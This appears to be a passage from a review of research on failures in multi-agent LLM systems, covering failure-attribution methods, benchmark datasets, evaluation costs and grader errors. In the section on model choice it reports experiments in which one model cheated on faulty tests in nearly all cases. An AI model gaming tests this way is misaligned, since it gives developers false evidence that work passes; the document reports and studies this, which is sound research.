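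The paper's appendix has some of the best evidence on the question. It compares two open-weight models, CodeLlama 7B and the larger and newer Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, in the same two systems. The table shows how often the annotator found selected failure modes in 400 runs, apparently 100 for each combination of model and system. The totals cover all 14 modes.

| Failure mode | ChatDev, CodeLlama | ChatDev, Qwen | MetaGPT, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, Qwen |
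|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | 97 | 96 | 99 | 35 |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 97 | 94 | 76 | 3 |
| Task derailment | 76 | 9 | 57 | 0 |
| Premature termination | 25 | 1 | 26 | 47 |
| Total for all modes | 801 | 293 | 580 | 213 |

The stronger model reduced the total number of failures by 63% in both systems, far more than one would expect if design were the main cause. But it barely changed step repetition and missed stopping points in ChatDev, though it greatly reduced both in MetaGPT. Something in ChatDev's design seems to keep causing these two failures, or to make the annotator report them when they haven't occurred.

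Evidence from 2026 also supports both sides. Jha and colleagues tested single agents on diagnosing faults in computer systems. Gemini 3 Flash found the right cause at least once in 89% of scenarios, but found it on every run in only 51%. The researchers then built a system in which ordinary code selects what to examine next and records the findings, while the model assesses one component at a time. The average score rose sevenfold on a measure that counts a diagnosis only if most runs reach it. A model that already did well could not have improved that much, so most of the gain presumably came from weaker ones. The method also relies on a map of the dependencies between components, which many tasks lack.

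Nechepurenko and Shuvalov found that design had much smaller effects. Their five arrangements had average squared forecasting errors between 0.153 and 0.181, and no pairwise difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The agents could see the market price but could not search the web, so they had little new information to use, however well they were organised.

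In the runs that Shekkizhar et al. studied, much newer models still failed to contact the right colleague or check a claim. This fits the conjecture, but the researchers did not compare these models with older ones, and they suggest changing the model as at least part of the remedy for more than half of their 20 failure modes.

Vaid's experiments show most clearly how much the choice of model can matter. When the record included a cheat that had been accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, while GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in nearly all of them. Developers could have largely avoided this failure by choosing a different model, though hidden tests would also be sensible.

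Taken literally, the conjecture is probably right, because it only requires some of the 14 modes to still occur with better models. It is much less clear that design causes most failures. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov write that Cemri and colleagues found that 79% of failures come from specification and coordination "rather than from base-model limitations". That figure is the sum of the first two categories in version 2 of Cemri and colleagues' paper, and those categories don't establish causes. Cemri and colleagues list the limits of the underlying model as one reason agents disobey their instructions, even though they place that failure under system design. A more direct test would be to run the original seven systems on models from 2026 and label the traces in the same way, which none of these studies did.

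## Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

Failure attribution, which MAST does not attempt, means finding the agent and the step that caused a run to fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes using LLM judges for this because people do it slowly. Three experts spent 84 hours on the 184 failed runs in the paper's dataset, Who&When, and each was unsure about 15 to 30% of their own answers.

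### Two definitions of the cause

Zhang and colleagues look for the earliest error that led to the failure. They write the outcome of a trace τ as Z(τ), which is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose an agent made a mistake at step *t*, and let τ′ be the run that would have followed if it had acted correctly there. The mistake is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

When several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts as the cause.

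Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point of no return instead:

failure step = the smallest *t* for which every possible continuation of steps 1 to *t* fails

The agent that acted at this step is the responsible one. In the invented shop, the two definitions can pick different steps:

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Triage agent | Looks up order A-1042 and gets the right price, 40.00 |
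| 2 | Triage agent | Hands over to the refund agent with the message "Refund 400.00" |
| 3 | Refund agent | Proposes a refund of 400.00 |
| 4 | Checking agent | Approves the amount without comparing it with the order, and the shop pays at once |
| 5 | Refund agent | Tells the customer that 400.00 is on its way |

Under the first definition, the cause is step 2. If the triage agent had written 40.00, the refund would have been correct. Correcting step 4 would also have prevented the failure, but step 2 came earlier. Under the second definition, the cause is step 4, because until then the checking agent could still have stopped the payment. The agent at fault also differs, so a judge that follows one definition perfectly would score zero on this run under the other.

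A developer should probably fix both steps. The wrong amount came from the triage agent, but a working check would also catch wrong amounts from other sources.

Neither definition works if taken literally. Zhang and colleagues assume that the steps after a corrected mistake are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", so correcting even a harmless early slip would save the run. The second definition tends to pick too late a step, because an agent might still notice the error at the last moment, and failure is seldom strictly inevitable before an irreversible action or the end of the run. Chen and colleagues therefore add a rule that if a later agent has the job of catching a mistake and misses it, the cause is the step where it missed it.

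The annotators for *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal et al., 2026) marked the earliest failure from which the agent *does not* recover, which in the shop example could be step 2. The paper calls this the "first unrecoverable failure", though that sounds like the second definition. Its labels sometimes differ from those in Who&When. In one run, Who&When marks an early web-browsing failure. Barke and colleagues point out that the orchestrator recovered from it by switching to an agent that reads files, and they mark a file path that an agent invented later.

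### Three basic procedures

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for a judge to search a trace. The judge can read the whole trace at once and name the agent and step. It can go through the trace step by step and stop at the first step it considers a mistake. Or it can do a binary search, in which it decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains.

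The costs differ a lot. The table assumes a trace of 32 equally long steps and a step-by-step judge that rereads all earlier steps at each call.

| Procedure | Calls to the judge | Steps read in total |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1 | 32 |
| Step by step | Up to 32 | Up to 528 |
| Binary search | 5 | 62 |

The step-by-step judge uses little compute if the mistake comes early, but it can easily stop too soon, at a slip that another agent later corrects. A binary search cannot go back after choosing the wrong half. A judge that chose correctly 80% of the time would get all five choices right in 33% of traces. The choice is also hard because the later half may contain the visible damage from a mistake in the earlier half.

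### Results on Who&When

Who&When has 126 runs from teams that an algorithm assembled for each question and 58 from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system. In the original tests, the highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent that caused the failure and 14.2% for identifying the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

Two studies from October 2026 give more recent results. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that traces how an error spreads through a run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models by asking them directly which agent and step caused a failure. The first three rows below come from Liao and colleagues and the rest from Zheng and colleagues.

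| Method and model | Magentic-One, agent | Magentic-One, step | Generated teams, agent | Generated teams, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| All at once, GPT-4o | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| EMFA, GPT-4o | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Direct prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.1% | 25.0% | 61.9% | 50.8% |
| Direct prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.9% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 52.4% |
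| Direct prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 | 67.9% | 28.6% | 57.1% | 42.9% |
| Direct prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 46.0% |
| Direct prompt, Claude Opus 5 | 82.1% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 50.8% |

The newer models did about as well with a plain prompt as GPT-4o did with EMFA's elaborate procedure. The comparison is rough because the percentages from Zheng and colleagues are consistent with a test set of only 28 Magentic-One runs and 63 others. Each Magentic-One run changes the score on that group by 3.6 percentage points, and Opus 4.8 identified the correct step in just one more of those runs than Opus 5.

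In Zheng and colleagues' table, Opus 4.8 found the right step in 11 of the 28 runs, and the best small model found it in 3 with the same kind of prompt. This does not support their statement that the large models only modestly outperformed much smaller ones.

### Why steps are harder than agents

Opus 5 named the right agent in 23 of the 28 Magentic-One runs but the right step in only 10. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. An agent usually acts many times in a run, so a judge can name the right agent but the wrong step. A run also has many more steps than agents to choose from, and a judge that misses by one step gets no credit.

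Early mistakes are especially hard to find. On Magentic-One runs in Chen and colleagues' TraceElephant benchmark, step accuracy was 8% when the cause was in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. A bad plan can look reasonable until something fails much later. Huo and colleagues give the example of a wrong decision at step 7 that becomes visible only at step 50.

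People also agree less about steps than about agents. On TraceElephant, the annotators' first answers had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps. Alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement, but it allows for more than two raters. Some of the answers counted as judge errors are therefore probably defensible ones that the annotators decided against.

### What complete logs add

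The traces in Who&When record what each agent wrote, but not everything it received. If the refund agent proposes 400.00, a judge needs to see the agent's input to tell whether the agent misread a correct message or received a wrong one. Chen and colleagues estimate that for at least 21% of the Who&When failures, developers could not reliably attribute the failure from such logs.

TraceElephant, published in April 2026, therefore includes each agent's full input, the prompts and the system's design. It has 220 failed runs from three systems: Magentic-One; a second system, which assembles its own teams; and SWE-Agent, a single programming agent. For SWE-Agent, TraceElephant counts functions such as planning and editing code as the agents. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, averaged over the three systems. In the first two result columns, the judge's input included the right answer to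 the task or, for programming tasks, whether the tests had passed.

| Procedure | Agent, answer known | Step, answer known | Agent, answer unknown | Step, answer unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.2% | 28.1% | 58.0% | 22.7% |
| Step by step | 60.9% | 16.7% | 54.0% | 12.5% |
| Binary search | 38.9% | 12.9% | 37.4% | 9.1% |
| Judge that opens steps as needed | 65.9% | 30.3% | 59.1% | 26.1% |
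| The same, with partial replay | 66.7% | 33.3% | 60.6% | 27.6% |

When Chen and colleagues gave the judge that opens steps as needed only the agents' outputs, its accuracy fell from 66% to 54% at identifying the responsible agent and from 30% to 17% at identifying the step. The inputs mattered more than the prompts and design documents. A developer who controls the system can easily record the inputs, and doing so nearly doubled step accuracy with the same judge.

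### Dependency graphs and generated constraints

Even with a complete log, a judge has to separate the original mistake from the steps that merely repeat it. EMFA does this with a graph in which an arrow runs from each step that produces information to each step that uses it. The method has five stages:

1. Find the step where the failure became visible, such as a wrong final answer.
2. Build the graph from the trace.
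3. Follow the arrows back from the visible failure, then go forward again and mark where an error entered, spread, changed or disappeared. Separately, look for loops in which agents keep trying without making progress.
4. Choose up to two suspects from the graph and up to two from the loops.
5. Ask the model which repair would have prevented the failure.

In the shop example, the search would start from the 400.00 in step 5 and go back through steps 4 and 3 to the handoff in step 2. The amount is 40.00 in the order record in step 1, so the error entered at step 2.

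Looking for loops helped mainly with the generated teams, where step accuracy rose from 33.3% to 50.0%. Some of this gain may come from choosing from four candidates instead of two. EMFA beat the best earlier method on Magentic-One by only two runs out of 58. It also worked better with GPT-4o than with three newer open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, which may mean that Liao and colleagues fitted its prompts and rules to GPT-4o.

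AgentRx, built by Barke and colleagues, gives the judge a list of violated constraints instead of a graph. A language model writes the constraints from the tool schemas, any company policy and the trace so far. Each constraint specifies when it applies and what test the step must pass. Code runs the tests it can, and a language model handles the rest. In one example, an agent reports 11 available T-shirt options, but a constraint check that counts the options in the tool's response gives a different number.

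For the shop, a constraint might require any refund amount an agent states to match the order record. Steps 2 and 3 would both break it. The judge would then read the trace with this list of violations and choose the first one that explains the failure. It is allowed to overrule a violation because the generated constraints can be wrong.

Barke and colleagues tested AgentRx on 170 failed runs from customer service, cloud operations, Magentic-One and several older datasets, with GPT-5 as the default model. They report that it was on average 75% better than earlier methods at locating the step that caused a failure. This is a relative gain, as a rise from 20% to 35% would be.

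### Planted errors and natural ones

The highest published step accuracy comes from a method that picks the faulty step without using a language model. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple ranker on failed runs with known causes. The ranker represents each step by the words and short character strings it contains, and learns which of these features distinguish the faulty step from the others in the same run. It takes about nine milliseconds per trace on an ordinary processor.

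| Dataset | Failed runs | Origin of the errors | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro | 6,257 | Planted | 90.9% |
| TraceElephant | 218 | Natural | 27.1% |
| CatchBench, with runs from Who&When | 126 | Natural | 37.5% |

Agent accuracy is available only for the first dataset, where it was 85.1%. It can be lower than step accuracy because it averages over only the multi-agent systems.

The 90.9% result is weak evidence that the ranker can locate natural failures. Runs in Who&When Pro average about six steps, compared with 27 in TraceElephant, and nearly half of the Who&When Pro runs have the error in the last step. The ranker still found 86.8% of the planted errors with the task hidden and the content words masked, so it may have learned to recognise how planted errors are written. Its accuracy over all runs was 49.0% on agent frameworks that were not in its training data, slightly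 below the 49.4% from always choosing the last step.

RecordRoute may be more useful for shortlisting possible faulty steps. On CatchBench, the faulty step was among its top three in 77.8% of runs. But these runs average fewer than nine steps, and a standard text search that ranks steps by their similarity to the task had the faulty step in its top three in 65.9% of runs.

RecordRoute's results also bear on a claim by Zheng and colleagues that models' internal activations contain more information about failures than their answers do. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read these activations, on seven small open-weight models. For the generated teams, the probes found the right step in 37 to 48% of runs, while no prompt got above 24%.

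Unlike the prompted models, however, the probes were trained on labelled runs. So was RecordRoute, which reached 37.5% using little more than word counts, on what appears to be the same collection of generated teams. Much of the probes' advantage may therefore come from learning what the annotators tend to mark, rather than from information the model held but did not output.

Zheng and colleagues also identified attention heads that focus on the faulty step and strengthened their influence on the heads that produce the answer. This "grafting" raised step accuracy above what the best prompt achieved for all seven models on both parts of Who&When, though it lowered agent accuracy for some models. It requires access to a model's internals, so outside developers could not use it on Claude or GPT-5.6.

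### Finding every error, and noticing that a run failed

Some datasets mark all the errors in a trace instead of one cause. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had people annotate 148 traces using a taxonomy of error types. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. This score is not comparable with the 86% of marked errors that Jia and colleagues' judges later located.

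A list of all errors helps a developer improve the system in general, but it is less helpful for repairing one failure, because many errors don't affect the outcome. Barke and colleagues counted 295 failures in 44 Magentic-One runs, nearly seven per run, including ones the agents recovered from.

All of these tests start from runs already known to have failed, but developers often don't have a list of such runs. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 multi-agent systems on models such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that 75% of the failures raised no error signal. In these cases, the system finished normally but returned an incomplete or wrong answer. Exceptions and timeouts together made up 8% of failures.

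Ma and colleagues also gave three judges the same final responses, correct answers and list of failure types. The judges often agreed on whether a run had failed but not on the type of failure. In one run, the system apologised that its tools could not determine the country of a member of an Indian state legislature. GPT-OSS-120B labelled this an empty prediction, while Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled it a wrong fact. Neither label fits well, so the disagreement may be partly due to the list of types.

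The judges also lacked information about how the runs had ended. A judge given only the text could count a run as a success even if the system repeated the right answer in a loop and never submitted it.

### Is there a single cause?

In the shop's refund example, either of two corrections would have made the run succeed. Choosing the earlier one is a convention that makes scoring possible, but it doesn't show which error caused the failure.

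In other runs, no single correction prevents the failure. Suppose the triage agent passes on the wrong amount and the refund agent then pays the wrong customer. Correcting either mistake still leaves a bad refund, so the run has no decisive error under the first definition. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to such cases by choosing the correction that reduces the failure most. This requires judging how bad each remaining error is, for example whether refunding 400.00 to the right customer is better or worse than refunding 40.00 to the wrong one.

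Loops cause a different problem. In one of the systems that Ma and colleagues tested, an agent found the right answer, but the replanning agent kept rejecting it until time ran out. They use this example to show how hard attribution is, and write that failures often cannot be traced to a single component. Yet the first definition clearly identifies the first rejection as the failure step, while the second leaves the step unclear because the replanning agent could have accepted the answer in any later round.

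Sometimes no agent is at fault. Barke and colleagues found that 20.5% of the Magentic-One failures began when a safety policy or an access restriction blocked the agents, and 14.3% of the failures in a cloud-operations system began with a connection problem. A judge that has to name an agent will be wrong in these cases. AgentRx lets the judge mark the cause as inconclusive.

### Replaying a run with one step corrected

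When a definition of the cause depends on what would have happened otherwise, correcting the suspected step and running the rest again would test it directly. Most attribution methods do not do this. EMFA and DCFA instead prompt a language model to predict the result.

Chen and colleagues replay part of the run. Their judge proposes up to three suspect steps and predicts what should happen if each one is corrected. The software restarts the run at each suspect step, changes the agent's input to steer it away from the mistake, and checks the next three steps. Across 220 runs, this identified the right step about six more times than reading the trace alone. Because the judge wrote its own predictions, a wrong theory could still appear to pass.

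They stop after three steps because they found that many runs would fail later anyway because of flaws in the system's design. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it means the replay cannot show that a step was decisive. Under the definition that Zhang and colleagues use, a step is decisive only if correcting it makes the run succeed.

A full replay would be better evidence, but only if the developer runs it many times with and without the correction and compares the success rates. Suppose the developer restarts the refund from step 2 ten times without changing anything, and the triage agent writes the right amount in six of those runs. One success after the correction would then be weak evidence that the correction helped.

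Replays can also show how errors interact. With two suspected errors, the developer can correct the first, the second, both or neither. If the run succeeds only when both are corrected, the errors caused the failure jointly. Each additional suspected error doubles the number of combinations. Seven, about the number of failures in an average Magentic-One run, would require testing 128 combinations several times each.

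Replay also requires a copy of the environment as it was at that step. For example, a shop that replayed failed refund runs on its live system would issue any refunds from those runs again.

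## The cost of running and repeating agent evaluations

Replaying a failed run can show whether a correction would have made it succeed, but every replay costs money. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ruled out such replays in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* because of the cost. They had already spent about $40,000 on their leaderboard, HAL, and had run most evaluations only once.

### Why one task costs so much

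A question in an ordinary benchmark usually takes one model call. An agent task takes many steps, and the model normally rereads the history at each one. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens, the pieces of text that providers charge for. After 30 steps the history is 30,000 tokens long, but the model has read 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 30,000 = 465,000 tokens. Caching reduces the bill by discounting text that the model has recently processed. If another model plays the customer, it has to reread the conversation too.

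HAL's episodes averaged about 115,000 tokens each. According to Nexithon Technologies' *AI Agents Broke the Token Bill* (2026), a coding or research agent uses about 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat reply, and usage on the same task can vary 30-fold between runs. That makes it hard to budget for an evaluation.

A judge that reads the finished trace once adds little cost, since it would read only 30,000 tokens in the example. But detailed grading can cost more than the run itself. PaperBench asks agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers and grades them on 8,316 criteria. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of one attempt by OpenAI's o1 at about $400 per paper. Grading that attempt costs $66 with the smaller o3-mini, but would cost about $830 with o1.

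### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

HAL combines a public leaderboard with shared software for running agents. A developer wraps an agent in a function that takes a task and returns an answer. The software runs each task in its own environment, logs every model call, adds up the cost and scores the result. Kapoor and colleagues cut evaluation time from weeks to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines at once.

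The paper reports 21,730 episodes, run with nine models on nine benchmarks at an average cost of $1.84 each. Hugging Face describes this as 81 combinations of model and benchmark, each run once. The paper lists 186 full evaluations, in which an agent attempts a whole benchmark, because some models ran with several scaffolds or levels of reasoning. Its main analysis uses 142 of them.

The costs below are averages over the agents that Kapoor and colleagues tested.

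| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Full evaluation | Per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | Analyses scientific data | 102 | $13 | $0.13 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles airline customers' requests | 50 | $49 | $0.98 |
| Online Mind2Web | Uses websites | 300 | $452 | $1.51 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces the results of papers | 45 | $109 | $2.42 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes problems in software | 50 | $326 | $6.52 |

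Some agents cost far more than average to evaluate. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need web searches and reasoning, the average cost was $368. Hugging Face found costs from $7.80 to $2,829 on the live leaderboard in April 2026, before any discount for caching. The most expensive agent used OpenAI's o3 with a general-purpose scaffold and got 28.5% of the answers right, while another agent got 57.6% right for $1,686. Kapoor and colleagues left the general-purpose scaffold out of their main GAIA results because they had not run it with every model, so $2,829 is an extreme figure. They also skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, where they expected its evaluations to cost about $20,000, half as much as the whole project.

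The scaffold can change the cost several times over. Kapoor and colleagues point to a ninefold gap on Online Mind2Web between Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold and GPT-5 with SeeAct. That comparison changes the model and the scaffold together, but their results also allow a comparison within each model:

| Model | Browser-Use | SeeAct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40% success for $1,577 | 37% success for $246 |
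| GPT-5 | 32% success for $736 | 42% success for $171 |

Changing only the scaffold multiplied the cost by 6.4 for Sonnet 4 and by 4.3 for GPT-5.

Hugging Face also cites a $22,000 study by Exgentic in which the cost of the same tasks varied 33-fold between configurations, and treats this as evidence that the scaffold matters. The difference supports that conclusion only if the cheapest and most expensive configurations used the same model, which the article does not establish. Nexithon cites a study of six models in which changing only the orchestration cut the cost per task by 41%, from about $0.21 to $0.12. The 33-fold difference is therefore probably a poor guide to what a developer could save by changing the scaffold.

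Spending more money often did not improve results. The most expensive agent was on the frontier of cost and accuracy in only one of the nine benchmarks. In the other eight, developers could have matched or beaten its accuracy for less money. More reasoning did not raise accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The paper's abstract describes this as lower accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties. Most of the comparisons relied on single evaluations, so chance probably decided some of them.

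Kapoor and colleagues also had language models read 2,184 traces, about a tenth of the total. This uncovered faults in the evaluation itself and cases where agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. On two benchmarks, almost every episode had at least one failed tool call, even when the agent eventually succeeded. Agents that corrected an error partway through were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, though this may be because errors are easier to correct on easier tasks.

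### Falling prices and shorter benchmarks

HAL's costs use prices from September 2025, and model prices can fall quickly. The price of o3, for example, had already dropped by 80% since its release. *How 20 Vercel AI SDK tickets drove the agent cost gap* (Dolezal, 2026) provides more recent costs for two programming agents on the same 49 coding tickets. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 cost an estimated $44.00, or 90 cents per attempt, and Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27.29, or 56 cents per attempt.

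In HAL, Claude Opus 4.1 with the SWE-Agent scaffold cost about $36 per task on SWE-bench Verified Mini. The tasks were different, and HAL's figures for that scaffold don't account for caching, so the comparison is only a rough measure of how far prices have fallen. It still suggests that $40,000 would now pay for far more attempts at tasks of this kind.

Evaluators rarely want to keep testing old models on old tasks, so falling token prices may not lower their costs. Nexithon observes that companies' spending on AI rose while token prices fell, because agents used so many more tokens. Evaluation budgets could easily rise too as tasks get longer.

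Evaluators can also save money by using fewer tasks, though this works much better for static benchmarks, where a model only answers questions. Hugging Face cites work by Perlitz and colleagues, who cut the computing needed for HELM, a broad test of language models, by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking. For agents, a method by Ndzomga achieves only a 2- to 3.5-fold reduction. It keeps the tasks with past success rates between 30 and 70%, because a task that every agent passes or every agent fails doesn't help rank them. A 100-fold cut would reduce HAL's $40,000 cost to $400, while a 3.5-fold cut would reduce it to about $11,400.

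The shortened benchmark preserves the agents' ranking but not their success rates, because Ndzomga's method removes the easiest and hardest tasks. A shop therefore could not use it to estimate how many refunds its agents would get right.

### Success in every attempt

An agent that succeeds once may fail the next time. The measure pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

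pass^k = *p*ᵏ

An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or about 43%. At a 95% success rate, pass^8 is about 66%, and at 99% it is about 92%.

The similar-looking pass@k is the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For the 90% agent and eight attempts, it is almost exactly 100%. It suits a programmer who can run the agent several times and keep the best result. A refund agent usually gets one attempt per customer, so the shop needs to know how consistent the agent is.

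Pass^k for a benchmark is the average of *p*ᵏ across its tasks, which can differ greatly from the average success rate raised to the power *k*. Hugging Face cites a result from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, in which the success rate fell from 60% for a single attempt to 25% for succeeding on all eight attempts. If every task had a 60% chance of success, the agent would have succeeded all eight times on only 0.6⁸, or 1.7%, of tasks. The agent must therefore have been highly reliable on a good share of the tasks and unreliable on the rest.

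To estimate pass^k for one task, an evaluator can run *n* attempts, count the *c* successes, and calculate the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes:

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *c*. With nine successes in ten attempts, the estimate for pass^2 is 36/45, or 80%. Squaring the observed success rate would give 81%, and that method overestimates pass^2 on average. The error is small here but grows when *k* is close to *n*.

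### Sampling error and repeated tasks

A benchmark is also only a sample of the tasks an agent could face. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, an approximate 95% interval for its true success rate is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If an agent succeeds on 60% of 50 tasks, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.24 / 50), or about 14 percentage points. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. To halve this interval, the evaluator needs four times as many tasks.

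Many of the differences on HAL are smaller than this. On the 50 tasks of SWE-bench Verified Mini, nine of the 12 model configurations that used SWE-Agent scored between 44 and 54%, a range of only five tasks. Their costs ranged from $163 to $1,790. Comparing two agents task by task is more precise than comparing their averages, because both attempt the same tasks, but 50 tasks still provide little evidence of which of the nine was best.

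Repeating the same tasks helps less than adding new ones. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take skilled people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If the agent succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results, the correlation between attempts at the same task is about 0.67. The formula for effective runs that Gan and colleagues used then gives, for eight attempts at each of 50 tasks,

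400 / (1 + 7 × 0.67) ≈ 70

At a 60% success rate, the interval would shrink from plus or minus 14 points to plus or minus 11, at eight times the cost. Running 400 different tasks once each would shrink it to about plus or minus 5 points.

Hugging Face estimates that a "statistically credible" version of HAL, with eight runs of everything, would cost about $320,000. Most of the extra money would go towards measuring consistency and would do little to make the average scores more precise. Even if prices fell by 80%, it would cost $64,000. Repeated runs are still necessary for pass^k, and new tasks also add costs because someone has to write each task and its reference.

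### Models, scaffolds, roles and tools

A multi-agent system has more parts to vary. Suppose the invented shop has a triage agent, a refund agent and a checking agent, and could run each on any of four models. That gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. With two scaffolds and two sets of tools to choose from, there are 256 systems to test.

Running each system once on 50 tasks would take 12,800 episodes. At HAL's average of $1.84 per episode, that would cost about $23,600, or $188,000 with eight attempts per task. The true cost could well be higher, since several agents make calls in each episode.

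The shop could instead start with one system and change one thing at a time. It would then test only 12 systems: the original, nine with a different model in one role, one with the other scaffold and one with the other tools. But this could miss components that work well only together. On Online Mind2Web, all four configurations of Claude models did better with Browser-Use, while four of the five configurations of OpenAI models did better with SeeAct. A developer who chose Browser-Use after testing with Claude and then switched to GPT-5 would have had a worse and more expensive agent than with SeeAct.

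### Long tasks and skilled people

METR measures agents by their time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person, so METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks. It normally estimates a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts.

Long tasks make agent evaluations expensive. In January, METR (2026) expanded its task collection from 170 to 228 and increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Having skilled people attempt each of those 31 tasks once would take at least 248 hours of work. By May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

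The evaluations also take people's time. METR runs each task six times, about 1,000 runs in total. In theory this takes a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need repairs and several people have to review suspicious runs.

The human times are also uncertain because each task has few human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that accounting for this uncertainty widened the intervals around models' horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the trend is much more certain than any one model's horizon.

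High reliability is even harder to establish. An agent would have to complete about 300 independent tasks without failing to show, with 95% confidence, that it succeeds at least 99% of the time. Nearly all of those tasks would also have to be sound. METR (2026) points out that if faulty tasks capped every model's score at 98%, every model's estimated time horizon for 99% reliability would be zero.

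In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this METR report adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original collection, along with more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, but they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

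Code cannot score a task like that, so each result takes a researcher's time, which cheaper tokens don't reduce. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

METR's tasks are also self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. The natural comparison for a multi-agent system on a project of that size would be a team of people, and an evaluator would need several teams to do the same project to learn how much human results vary.

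## Errors in graders, logs and leaderboards

An evaluator can run an agent on many tasks and still publish a wrong score if the software that grades the runs or stores the results has faults. These faults are hard to notice. For example, if the grader never runs, the leaderboard may show a 0, the same score as a failed task.

Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found four such errors in two public leaderboards, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) and the τ²-bench leaderboard. Liu ran no agents and worked only from the traces, logs and code that the two projects had released.

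### Episodes that never reached the grader

HAL ran nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks, using both a Tool-Calling scaffold designed for that benchmark and its own general-purpose agent, the Generalist. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower. A reader could easily conclude that general-purpose agents are worse at such tasks.

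But τ-bench grades an episode only if it ends with the agent transferring the customer to a person or the simulated customer replying with a stop signal. The Generalist often sent a closing message and exited, and the simulated customer usually didn't reply with the signal. In those cases, the grader never checked the database, and HAL recorded a failure. The grader ran in 98% of the Tool-Calling episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's.

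Liu identified the ungraded episodes from the raw logs, replayed the agents' own calls and applied the benchmark's grading rule. The Generalist's accuracy over all its runs rose from 0.30 to 0.43, which closed its 13-point gap with Tool-Calling. It still trailed on seven of the nine models, mostly by a few points but by 11 with o3. With only 40 to 82 Generalist episodes per model, the small gaps are weak evidence of a real difference.

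Most of the improvement came from tasks that require no change to the database. The benchmark passes these if the agent leaves the data alone, even if it did nothing useful. On tasks that do require a change, accuracy rose only from 0.28 to 0.33, but this gain is more convincing because the agent had made the required change in all 23 episodes that now passed. HAL's ranking was therefore wrong under the benchmark's own rule. It is less clear whether the two scaffolds serve customers equally well.

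### Doubled costs and extra actions

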